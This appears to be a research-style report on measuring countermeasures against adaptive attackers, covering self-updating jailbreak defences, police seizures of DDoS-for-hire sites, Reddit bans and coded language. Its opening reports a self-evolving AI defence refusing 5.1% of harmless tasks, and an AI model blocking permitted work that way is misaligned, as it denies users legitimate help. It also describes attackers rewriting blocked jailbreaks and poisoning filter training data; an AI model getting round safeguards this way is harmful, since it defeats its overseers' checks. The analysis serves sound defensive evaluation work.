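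An automatic update gives attackers a way to influence the defence. Spammers tried this on Gmail years ago, and the risk now extends to filters that learn from jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues found that corrupting just 1% of a filter's training data could make it block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless message, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. To limit this risk, CAITLYN keeps its shared rule library off by default and requires human experts to review contributions. Its designers analysed this protection but did not test it against an attacker.

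A second danger is that the updated defence stops catching old attacks. Piet and colleagues avoid this by keeping all past data, though the training set then grows every week. Potteiger and colleagues keep the old attackers in the training mix. CAITLYN allows at most 256 active rules and gradually retires unused ones. This saves effort, but a rule may go unused because attackers have given up on the attack it stops. If the defender removes the rule, the attack may come back.

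Updates can also make a defence block more and more ordinary use. After learning from harmful tasks, the self-evolving defence refused 5.1% of the harmless tasks in one test, up from zero. Some mistakes occurred because the judge marked legitimate tasks as harmful when a single step looked suspicious, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting policies then blocked similar tasks. Such errors can reinforce themselves, because blocking a task prevents the system from learning that it was harmless.

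Each of these problems becomes more serious if the updates never end. Liang and colleagues let an attacker read CAITLYN's four new rules and make up to five attempts to rewrite each blocked attack. Of the 113 blocked attacks, 50 could not get past the rules because the attacker's goal contained text that the rules matched. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. One more update caught all 38, but it raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. If every later round added as much, the rate would be over 16% after ten rounds. Liang and colleagues stopped after one round, so nobody knows whether the next would have raised the rate by more or less.

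Retraining may also cycle between the same defences, like the filter in the earlier example that kept switching between strict and lax settings. Keeping old attacks in the training data makes this less likely, but a defender has to measure results over several rounds to know whether retraining is making progress.

### Is the defender gaining?

Testing each update only on the attacks that prompted it doesn't show whether the defence can stop new ones, which is the usual weakness of a fixed test set. It is better to keep every version of the defence and every collection of attacks, and to have attackers start afresh after each update. The invented results below illustrate how much this can change an evaluation's conclusions.

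| Attacks designed against | Success on version 1 | Success on version 2 | Success on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Version 2 | not tested | 55% | 4% |
| Version 3 | not tested | not tested | 50% |

Each update blocks nearly all the attacks from the previous round, cutting their success rate from 60% to 5% and then from 55% to 4%. But attackers who start afresh against versions 1, 2 and 3 succeed 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, so the defender has gained very little. Version 3 has also lost much of version 2's protection against the oldest attacks, which now succeed 30% of the time, up from 5%.

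Potteiger and colleagues and Liang and colleagues each tested a new attack and updated the defence against it, but neither group tested a new attack on the updated defence. Le and colleagues come closer, because their attackers adapt while the defence is learning. The attacks that still succeeded took a median of 11.5 rounds of revision to find, compared with 3 without a defence. This is a sign of progress, though it comes from one series of 100 harmful requests and one attack program. Such comparisons also need a fixed false-positive rate.

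Success rates do not measure how long attacks keep working. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new attack as soon as the defender patches the old one, and needs S hours to find it. If the defender then needs T hours to notice and patch it, a working attack exists for a share T/(S + T) of the time. With S = 20 and T = 72, that share is 78%. Cutting the patch time to 10 hours reduces it to 33%, while keeping the original patch time and making the search ten times as long reduces it to 26%. An attacker with several unused attacks can replace a patched one immediately, so neither improvement helps much until those attacks run out.

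## Measuring a countermeasure's effect after it is in use

A tester who launches the attacks knows how many there were, but nobody knows the number once a defence is in use, because its records contain only the attacks it caught. So in the earlier example of a filter facing 1,000 attacks a day, the log could not show why catches had fallen. AI companies' misuse reports, covered in a later section, have the same limitation.

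### What the defender never learns

A bank that blocks a payment never finds out whether the customer would have reported it as fraud. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which named this difficulty, illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another offence on bail only if the judge releases him, so earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

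A bank can estimate how many of its blocked payments were fraudulent by letting a few through at random. Suppose it blocks 1,000 payments a day and releases 10 of them, and customers later report 7 of the 10 as fraud. Each released payment represents 100 blocked ones, so about 700 of the blocked payments were probably fraudulent and 300 were honest. Ten payments are too few for a reliable estimate, but a month of releases would provide about 300. In exchange, the bank lets through about seven frauds a day. An AI developer could hardly answer randomly chosen requests for help with a weapon, but a person can read and judge a sample of the refused requests.

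The opposite gap is usually larger. Defenders tend to treat whatever the filter lets through as harmless unless someone complains, so retraining can reinforce the filter's misses, as it can when a filter labels its own training data.

### Patrols that justify themselves

Selective records do the most damage when the defender also uses them to choose where to look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Some police forces used software to predict where crime would occur, sent patrols there, and updated the predictions with the crimes those patrols found. Lum and Isaac had shown in 2016 that such software, given Oakland's records of drug crime, would keep sending police to areas where they had already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread.

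Ensign and colleagues explained the problem using an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the program draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 12% of visits to neighbourhood A and 10% of visits to B. In the long run, almost every patrol goes to A, although A has only a fifth more crime. If the two rates were equal, the eventual split would depend largely on luck in the first few weeks.

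When A receives 80% of the patrols, the police find an average of 9.6 crimes in A and 2 in B over 100 days. A therefore appears to have nearly five times as much crime as B, although its true crime rate is only 1.2 times as high. The proposed remedy counts a discovery less often the more patrols the neighbourhood gets. The program adds a ball for only 20% of the discoveries in A and 80% of those in B, which gives an average of 1.92 and 1.6 new balls. These numbers match the true ratio of 1.2, and patrols gradually settle at 55% for A and 45% for B.

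Crime reports from residents weaken the runaway loop but do not remove it. Moderators who search for abuse wherever they last found it can create the same loop, as can a security team that investigates only the accounts its filter flags. The weighting correction works only if the team keeps checking everywhere at least occasionally, because weighting cannot recover information from places nobody checks.

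### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

Prevalence is the share of all activity that is harmful, estimated independently of what the defence catches. The usual method is to have people judge a random sample of all activity on the service without knowing what the filter decided.

Suppose the filter in the earlier example lets through 100,000 messages a day. Before attackers changed their methods, 50 of these were attacks, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain one on average. Afterwards, 390 were attacks, and the sample would contain about eight. In a seasonal lull, it would contain fewer than one. The sample therefore distinguishes a new form of attack from a real fall in attacks, which the count of catches could not do. It does not show whether the filter or the season caused a real fall.

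Facebook publishes estimates of how often its users see content that breaks its rules, based on reviewers' judgments of a sample of views. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech, and for the next quarter 7 or 8. Between those quarters, the number of pieces of hate speech that Facebook acted on rose from about 22 million to about 27 million. Together, these figures suggest that Facebook was finding more of the hate speech before people saw it, though the rise in the number of pieces acted on might, by itself, have suggested that hate speech was spreading.

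Prevalence has weaknesses as a measure. It falls if users watch more harmless videos, even if they see as much hate speech as before. It also depends on what Facebook's rules prohibit, and Facebook can change those rules. Although the reviewers' judgements don't depend on the filter, they aren't independent of Facebook.

Rare harms take a lot of reviewing to measure this way. At a prevalence of 0.1%, estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes a sample of about 384,000 items. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each would spend 3,200 hours on them. If the prevalence is one in a million, the sample must contain 384 million items. Reviewer errors also distort the estimate more when harms are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful, a true prevalence of 0.1% is measured as about 0.2%.

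Defenders can review fewer items for the same precision by sampling suspicious items more heavily and giving each one less weight. Suppose that a million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and that 900 of these are among the 10,000 that a filter finds most suspicious. A simple random sample of 10,000 would estimate the number of harmful items with a standard error of 316. Taking 5,000 items from the suspicious group and 5,000 from the rest cuts this to about 146. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the unsuspicious group, where each sampled item represents 198 items and where a successful new attack would be.

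### Designs that can show cause

To tell whether a countermeasure caused a change in prevalence, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the countermeasure. Even a perfect measure of prevalence does not provide this estimate, and adaptive attackers complicate every way of making it.

A randomised holdout leaves the defence off for a small, randomly chosen share of users or messages, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. But attackers respond to the service as a whole, so the defence can also affect attacks on the unprotected group. Suppose a service faces 1,000 attacks a day, all successful, until a new defence deters half of them and blocks 60% of the rest. Only 200 attacks now succeed, a reduction of 80%. If the service leaves a random 1% of users unprotected and attackers cannot tell which, those users receive 5 attacks, which all succeed. The other 99% receive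 495, of which 198 succeed. Measured per user, the defence seems to prevent only 60% of successful attacks, because the unprotected users also benefit from deterrence, just as hidden trackers in some cars can deter thieves from stealing cars without them. If attackers can find the unprotected users, the comparison instead overstates the defence's effect.

Randomising whole countries instead of users would capture more of the deterrent effect if attackers rarely cross from one country to another. But a company that operates in 20 countries would then have only 20 units to compare, and one large attack campaign could dominate the result.

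In a staggered release, every region eventually gets the countermeasure, ideally in random order, and regions still waiting serve as the comparison. This is often easier to justify than a permanent holdout. However, the estimate can be biased if the evaluator compares later regions with ones that already have the countermeasure. Suppose attacks fall by 40 in a region's first month with the countermeasure, then rise by 30 as attackers adapt. If the second region starts while attacks in the first are rising, subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent reduction of 70 instead of 40, because adaptation in the first region makes the countermeasure look better in the second. Attackers who adapted in the first region may also be ready when the countermeasure reaches the next one.

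When evaluators cannot randomise, they often look for a comparison group that did not receive the countermeasure and subtract its change from the change in the group that did. This method, which economists call "difference-in-differences", assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Displacement breaks this assumption, as in the earlier example of two similar services, because each attack that moves into the comparison group counts twice. Diffusion of benefits has the opposite effect and hides part of the improvement. A more distant comparison group is less likely to be contaminated but is usually less similar.

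An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The evaluator fits a model to the period before the countermeasure and checks whether later figures depart from it. For weekly counts of attacks, a typical model is

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + c × I

where I is 1 while the countermeasure is supposed to be working and 0 at other times. The countermeasure then multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^c, so a c of −0.4 means a fall of about a third. The model can allow for a gradual trend or a regular summer dip. It cannot allow for something else that happened in the same week, and the evaluator has to decide how long I stays at 1.

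### Seizing websites that sell attacks

Police action against "booters" shows how these methods work in practice. Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic from many computers until it stops working. They sell to people with little technical skill, often for about $20 a month. Gamers use the attacks to knock opponents offline, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams.

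*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the largest police operation against booters up to that time. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in the first wave.

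Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters. When people looking for a replacement for a seized site registered on one, they saw a warning that the police were running it. The agency wanted customers to wonder whether the next site they tried also belonged to the police.

Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor the booters and choose which ones to seize. They had unusually good access as a result, and perhaps a reason to hope for success. They combined several kinds of data:

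- Visits to seized sites. The police redirected each seized domain to a warning page, which the researchers hosted. They recorded 1.8 million ordinary visits after removing bots and other automated traffic.
- Estimated visits to 94 booter domains from Similarweb, a web analytics company. These covered the months before the seizures and the sites that came back. The estimates were lower than the researchers' own counts but rose and fell with them, with a correlation of 0.81.
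- Attack records from four sources over two years. Two of these, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy computers. The third is Netscout, a company that receives alerts from its customers' networks. The fourth consists of the running totals that booters publish to attract customers, which the researchers copied from 207 sites every Monday.
- About 1,700 posts on a hacking forum and 34,000 messages from booters' channels on Telegram, a messaging service.

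The decoys imitate badly configured computers that booters use to amplify their attacks. An attacker sends one of these computers a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the computer sends the victim a much larger reply. This method uses UDP, an internet protocol in which the sender's address is easy to forge. The decoys reveal who the victim is, but they miss attacks that use TCP, another common protocol, or that come directly from hijacked computers.

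### Sites, visits and attacks

Counting websites makes the operation look like a failure. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Operators also got replacement sites online faster, with the median time from registering a domain to having it online falling from eight hours to two.

The countermeasure looks much more effective when measured by visits. The first-wave sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements settled at about 5,000, even though most had nearly the same name. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80–90%, though those daily figures imply 75–80%. The second wave cut visits to these replacements by another 70%, but visits recovered within two weeks.

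The decoy sites attracted 7,001 visits in two months. On their best day they received about a third as many visits as the seized and returning first-wave sites combined, but interest faded within about a week. Visit counts are a poor measure of the decoys' effect, however, because a customer who became suspicious of every booter might well have avoided the decoys too.

Victims care more about the number of attacks. The next table shows how it changed after the first wave. The last column converts the coefficients of the researchers' time-series models into percentages.

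| Source | Attacks a week before | During the dip | Raw change | Model's estimate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | −44% | −39% (−62% to −3%) |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% | −43% (−63% to −13%) |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30% | −16% (−26% to −4%) |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | −20% | −1% (−8% to +6%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −18% | −13% (−20% to −5%) |

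Vu and colleagues summarise the effect of the booter seizures as a 20–40% cut in global attacks that lasted at most about six weeks. The sources agree on the direction and rough timing of the change but not on its size. Booters claim over a hundred times as many attacks as Netscout records, so their totals are useful only for tracking changes. The drop was clearest in UDP attacks, which researchers most often associate with booters, so the seizures are a more plausible cause than a general lull.

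Christmas is the main alternative explanation for the fall in attacks. Police often act in December because gamers are at home and attacks tend to increase, but researchers have often seen attacks fall around Christmas. At Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing, the same models show falls of 37% in Hopscotch and 18% in Netscout's UDP attacks, almost the same as a year later. AmpPot and the booters' own totals show a significant fall only in 2022. With two years of data, the models had only two Christmases from which to estimate the usual seasonal change. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the seizures. Acting on a randomly chosen date would have produced better evidence, but the police would have given up the chance to protect people during the holidays.

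None of the sources shows a significant effect from the second wave, but some rule one out better than others. AmpPot's interval runs from a fall of 58% to a rise of 9%, so it could easily have missed a large effect. Netscout's UDP figures and the booters' own totals are more precise and make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. The second wave was also much smaller than the first, so its weak result does not show that another operation as large as the first would fail.

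### Why attacks recovered when visits did not

The researchers could track visits only to the seized sites, their replacements and the police decoys. Customers who moved to another booter disappeared from the traffic figures but still contributed to the attack figures. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. They grew no faster than before, and most of the recovery came from small new sites. Some customers may also have switched to other methods of attack.

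Visit counts can also be misleading because some customers never visit the site themselves. Larger booters sell capacity to smaller ones, whose software places orders automatically. Months after the first wave, one customer's program was still sending hundreds of requests a day to a seized site, apparently without the customer noticing that they had no effect.

The seizures may have had a longer effect on beliefs. On the hacking forum, people talked more about the risk of arrest, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. Five years earlier, most comments about British police had concerned their lack of skill. In Telegram channels, messages fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. One operator called the business "risky and unsustainable" the day after the first wave. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. Forum posts are weak evidence about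 customers in general, though, because people who fear the police may stop posting.

The length of the follow-up period matters as much as the choice of what to count. If the Hopscotch figures fell from 45,000 to 25,000 a week for exactly six weeks and then returned to normal, the operation prevented 120,000 of the attacks that this network can detect. Those same 120,000 attacks would amount to an average fall of 44% over six weeks, 22% over twelve weeks and 5% over a year. Hopscotch's count rose above its earlier level after the dip, so a long follow-up might show an even smaller fall.

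A temporary fall in attacks can still be worthwhile. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that short disruptions are useful during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks are more common, and that they make operators lose time and money. The study does not estimate what an operation costs, so it does not show whether these benefits justify the expense.

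### Three verdicts on the 2018 seizures

On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues fitted an interrupted time series to nearly three years of data from decoy computers. They estimated that attacks fell by 32% (95% interval: 27% to 37%) and stayed down for ten weeks. Attacks on victims in the United States fell by 49%, but the researchers found no measurable change in France, which had its own French-language booters.

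*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about the same event. It examined traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a post by Kopp, explains that traffic to the computers that amplify attacks fell significantly, but traffic from them to victims did not. One seized booter had a spare domain ready, which was among the million most popular websites within three days. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's team found a smaller effect because its data covered only a few months, too short a period to adjust for seasonal changes.

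A third measure, the booters' own attack totals, began to rise again after March 2019, while the UDP attacks that the decoys detect stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to botnets, which send traffic directly to the victim and so bypass the decoys. An evaluator who had only the decoy data would have mistaken this change of method for a lasting success.

The estimated size and duration of the effect also depend partly on the researchers' choices. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods in which attacks fell well below the model's predictions, then matched those dips to known events. Arrests and sentencings were frequent enough in those years that one might have occurred near an unrelated dip by chance. Vu and colleagues started from the dates of the seizures, which is safer, but they too tried several durations to see which fitted best. They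 also describe the 2018 recovery as taking about six weeks, not ten.

Police action can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge. The Netherlands would therefore have been a very poor comparison group, and an evaluator who looked only at attacks there would have concluded that the operation had backfired.

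### Adverts that held demand flat

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Because the adverts appeared only in Britain, other countries could serve as a comparison.

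Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both series to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the British series had a slope of 3.2 and the American one a slope of 5.3. During the advertising campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, which meant attacks on British targets had stopped growing. If the British slope would otherwise have risen by 1.5, as the American one did, the adverts lowered it by 4.8.

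Displacement could not easily have produced this gap. Britain received only about 16% as many attacks as the United States, so even if all the missing British growth had moved to American targets, it would have raised the American slope by roughly half a point. A more serious weakness is that the adverts reached attackers in Britain while the figures count victims there, so the comparison works only if many attackers choose targets in their own country. The researchers think many do, because most victims seem to be other gamers and attacks follow the local time of day.

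Growth in Britain resumed in August, soon after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the adverts deterred new customers but had little effect on existing ones, which would explain why attacks stopped growing but did not fall. This explanation is plausible, but the study covers one campaign in one country. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven later European campaigns with a difference-in-differences design. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term.

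### The seizures of 2026

Police have since acted on a larger scale. In April 2026, an operation involving 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In September, the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. The department had already seized one of the service's domains in 2022, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026).

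Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how these operations affected attacks. The closest evidence is a count by the security company Link11, which recorded 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, partly credits law enforcement. But the April operation began on 13 April, when only about 44% of the half-year remained. If attacks had otherwise continued at a steady rate, the operation could explain a 42% fall only if it stopped nearly all of them from then until the end of June. A six-week cut of 40%, the most that Vu and colleagues found in 2022, would have lowered the half-year total by about 9%.

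Other police action, including a disruption of four large botnets in March, may account for some of the rest. The remaining attacks were also stronger, with new records for bandwidth and total data volume. In a count of attacks, one that briefly annoys a gamer weighs as much as one that takes a government service offline for a day, so victims could have been worse off even if the number of attacks really fell by 42%.

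## How users respond to content moderation

Content moderation covers everything a platform does about posts it does not want, from attaching a warning to closing a whole forum. Closing a forum is much like police seizing a booter's domain, because most of the users can go somewhere else. Those who stay on the platform may write differently, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they have become less hostile or have only learned to hide their hostility.

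Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a site divided into user-run forums called subreddits, because researchers could download nearly all of its public comments.

### Two forums closed in 2015

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people that had over 150,000 subscribers. It later closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 people who had posted in the first forum and 3,347 who had posted in the second. It matched each of them with someone who had never posted there but used similar forums, and whose account was similar in age, activity and popularity.

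The researchers measured hate speech using the 100 words most characteristic of each banned forum, as well as shorter lists of 18 and 23 words that human raters judged to be mainly hateful. The last two columns show how much the gap in hate-word use between former members and matched users shrank after the ban.

| Former members of | Stopped posting (matched users) | Deleted their accounts (matched users) | Fall, short word list | Fall, long word list |
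|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 21.2% (10.5%) | 12.0% (11.2%) | 91% | 82% |
| r/CoonTown | 19.3% (15.7%) | 21.3% (13.4%) | 81% | 59% |

The paper's summary gives the fall as "at least 80%", which is true of three of the four figures.

Many former members became more active in other subreddits, but hate speech there did not rise significantly among either the newcomers or the existing users. Members also set up replacement forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit, but they did not think it had made the internet less hateful, because some members had moved to other sites. On Voat, a Reddit imitator with very little moderation, they found 1,536 usernames identical to those of r/fatpeoplehate members.

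### How much of the fall was a change in behaviour?

Closing a forum reduces its members' measured hate speech even if their habits elsewhere don't change. Suppose someone writes 100 comments a month, half in a forum where 10% of their comments contain slurs and half elsewhere, where 1% do. That makes 5.5 comments with slurs a month. If the forum closes and the person writes all 100 comments elsewhere, still using slurs in 1% of them, the number falls to 1, a drop of 82%.

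Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, criticise the earlier study for including posts in the banned forums. They excluded such posts from their own study of a larger wave of bans on 29 June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits but did not suspend their users. They identified 112 of the largest subreddits and compared about 189,000 people who had commented in them with other Reddit users, using a dataset of about 1.8 billion comments.

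After the ban, the affected users' comments in other forums contained about 20% fewer slurs. Most of this fall remained when the researchers compared people commenting in the same discussion, so it was not mainly due to former members choosing politer forums or to stricter moderators in the forums they used. The 20% is a better estimate of changed behaviour than the 80% from 2015, although the two studies cover different bans and use different word lists.

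The 2020 ban did not drive people off Reddit either. Affected users left at about the same rate as everyone else, and those who had been most involved in the banned forums commented more in other ones. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report this increase as 10% in their introduction and 5% in their results, and attribute it to users of left-wing forums. They suggest that people carry the language of a hostile forum into their other conversations and gradually lose the habit once the forum is gone. Slur use did fall gradually, levelling off after about ten weeks.

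### Smaller and harsher elsewhere

Neither study could follow people who left Reddit. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities whose leaders had organised a move to their own website. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their lack of a partner on their looks and on women. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting.

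The researchers collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each event. They fitted a trend line to each period and measured the jump between the two lines, ignoring the 15 days on either side of the event. The table expresses each jump as a percentage of the average before the move.

| Daily figure | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
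| New users | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Some of the falls exceed 100% because the Incels forum had been growing quickly. By the time of the ban it was well above its average for the period, so it could fall by more than that average.

Posts per user rose after the move because the less active members stayed behind, not because the ban had energised those who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 members from The_Donald and 286 from Incels who had kept the same username. On Reddit, the matched members of The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts in 120 days, compared with 37 for all its users. After the move, the typical matched member wrote about 43% less than before.

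Toxicity, however, rose in The_Donald and showed no significant change in the Incels community. The researchers measured it with software that scores how rude or disrespectful a post is, applied to posts about subjects each community was fixated on, such as Democrats or feminism. In The_Donald, the share of highly toxic posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Among matched members who had written at least one toxic post on each site, the share rose by about 32%, so milder members dropping out cannot fully explain the increase. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 also agitated The_Donald's members, but the result held when the researchers left out the weeks that followed.

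A community can therefore become harsher while producing a smaller amount of harmful material overall. If the 42% rise applied to all of The_Donald's posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because total posts fell to 45% of their earlier level and 0.45 × 1.42 is 0.64. The toxic share would have had to more than double to cancel out the fall in activity. This estimate is rough because the toxicity figure covers only some subjects. A count of posts also doesn't measure how likely a small, angry group is to organise harassment or violence, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between such signals and real-world harm is unclear.

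The harsher tone may not mean the members' views had changed. Reddit's rules no longer applied to them, so they could post things they might previously have kept to themselves.

### The sites that receive them

A group that is small by Reddit's standards can overwhelm a smaller site. Reddit's r/funny averaged 250,000 active users a month, while its counterpart on Voat only ever had about 43,000 users. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues studied six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as gaming and technology through four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020, and found that average toxicity in these forums doubled.

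Users who had joined since the latest ban made up 60% to 80% of the active users in most periods, but in most months fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the leading established members. They seem to have changed the forums because there were so many of them. Tomašević and colleagues could not tell which newcomers came from banned subreddits and which had found Voat on their own, so the bans may not account for the whole increase.

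Users' talk about moving between sites is a poor measure of how many have moved. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments on Voat in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Posts and comments from the r/fatpeoplehate community rose from 180 to 46,750. The share that discussed moving from one site to the other fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, but the number of such messages rose from about 7 to about 260. These estimates rely on one person's reading of a sample. Software that searched for explicit talk of migration found only 13% of it.

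### Coded language

Users who stay on a platform can keep discussing a moderated subject by changing their wording. The best-known study of this is *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, named after a deliberately misspelt hashtag. Instagram had blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. The study examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to misspelt versions of these hashtags, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the misspelt tags attracted 15% to 30% more participation and support than posts with the original tags, and their other tags referred more often to self-harm.

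The moderation may not have caused that difference. The people who learn a new spelling are probably the most committed, just as the people who followed The_Donald to its new site were the most active. Someone who searches for the ordinary word is also less likely to come across the misspelt tags, so the block may have protected casual users even though the core group got around it.

Coded language also distorts measurements. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's word list includes common alternative spellings, but they acknowledge that users may have invented terms it does not contain. If users had replaced one slur in five with such a term, that would account for the entire 20% fall. They consider this unlikely because the ban was sudden and people would have found it hard to agree on new words. But users could have agreed on them over ten weeks, so the gradual fall is consistent with either a real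 decline or a switch to new terms. Having people read a random sample of comments, as in estimates of prevalence, would help to show which occurred.

### Acting on a guess about the filter

People who mean no harm also use coded language. "Algospeak" refers to words, such as "unalive" for "kill", that people alter or invent because they expect an algorithm to penalise the usual ones. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 creators on the video platform TikTok. The creators tried to anticipate how its software would classify their videos, and used spellings such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" to avoid restrictions they considered unjust. The interviews don't show how common the practice is or whether the new spellings worked.

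Creators can easily come to believe in a moderation rule that does not exist. Suppose one video in five gets few views by chance. A creator says "suicide" in a video that does badly, says "unalive" in the next, and sees it do better. The second video would do better four times out of five whatever words the creator used, but the improvement looks like proof that the platform suppressed the first. Other creators hear about it and copy the new word, and few of them try the old word again to check.

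In 2025, some Americans posting about protests against immigration raids called the protests a "music festival" because they expected platforms to hide the news. The BBC's *The Words You Can't Say on the Internet* (2025) reports little evidence that platforms were hiding it.

Beliefs may also have influenced the response to Reddit's bans. Chandrasekharan and colleagues heard from users in 2015 that members of other subreddits were trying not to attract the administrators' attention, in case their forum was banned next. Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that fear explains the fall in slurs in 2020, because Reddit was punishing forums, not individuals. But their reasoning holds only if users understood the policy, and the TikTok interviews give some reason to doubt that they did.

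False beliefs like these cause problems. Someone looking for help with suicidal thoughts may miss a video that says "unalive" instead of "suicide". If a platform responded by adding "unalive" to its filter, it would mostly block people who were never evading anything. It would also confirm their suspicion that the platform penalises certain words, and they would probably invent another substitute.

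### A model of speakers who know the filter

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, treat moderation as a case of strategic classification, with users choosing their best reply to an announced filter. Each user has something they sincerely want to write, but they can get more attention by bending it towards a harmful trend, such as an election rumour. The further they bend it, the more it costs them. A user's payoff is

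attention, if the filter allows the post − cost of changing it

Suppose a score from 0 to 10 measures how closely a post follows the trend. A published post earns one unit of attention per point, but changing it by some number of points causes a loss equal to a quarter of that number squared. Without a filter, everyone moves up by two points, which brings 2 units of attention and a loss of 1. Moving further would add more to the loss than to the attention. A person who sincerely wants to write a post at 5 therefore publishes it at 7.

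The model calls the square of this movement "distortion". A filter can reduce it, as the table shows for the same person.

| The filter blocks posts above | The person publishes at | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Not counted |

The person in the last row tones down their post because the filter would block what they sincerely wanted to write. Ahmadi and colleagues consider this an improvement and do not count it as distortion. Someone whose sincere post is at 9 would lose 6.25 by toning it down to 4 and gain only 4 from posting it, so they leave it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

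The platform wants to reduce distortion as much as possible without restricting too many people. It counts a person as restricted if the filter would block the post they would publish if there were no filter. A limit of 6 therefore restricts the person in the table, even though they can still publish what they sincerely meant.

A very lax filter hardly affects anyone, and a very strict one blocks so many sincere posts that little distortion is left to prevent. A filter reduces distortion most when many people's posts lie close to its limit, and that limit is often stricter than a platform concerned about free speech would like. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best compromise is NP-hard even for simple filters that add up weighted features, so an efficient method that always finds it probably does not exist. They developed an approximate method that produced the expected trade-off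 on artificial data, but they did not test it on real users.

The model's main weakness is that it equates a post's score with its meaning. Misspelling a hashtag lowers the score without changing the message. Someone who wants to publish a post that would score 7 could therefore disguise it to score 5, and the filter would have changed only the spelling.

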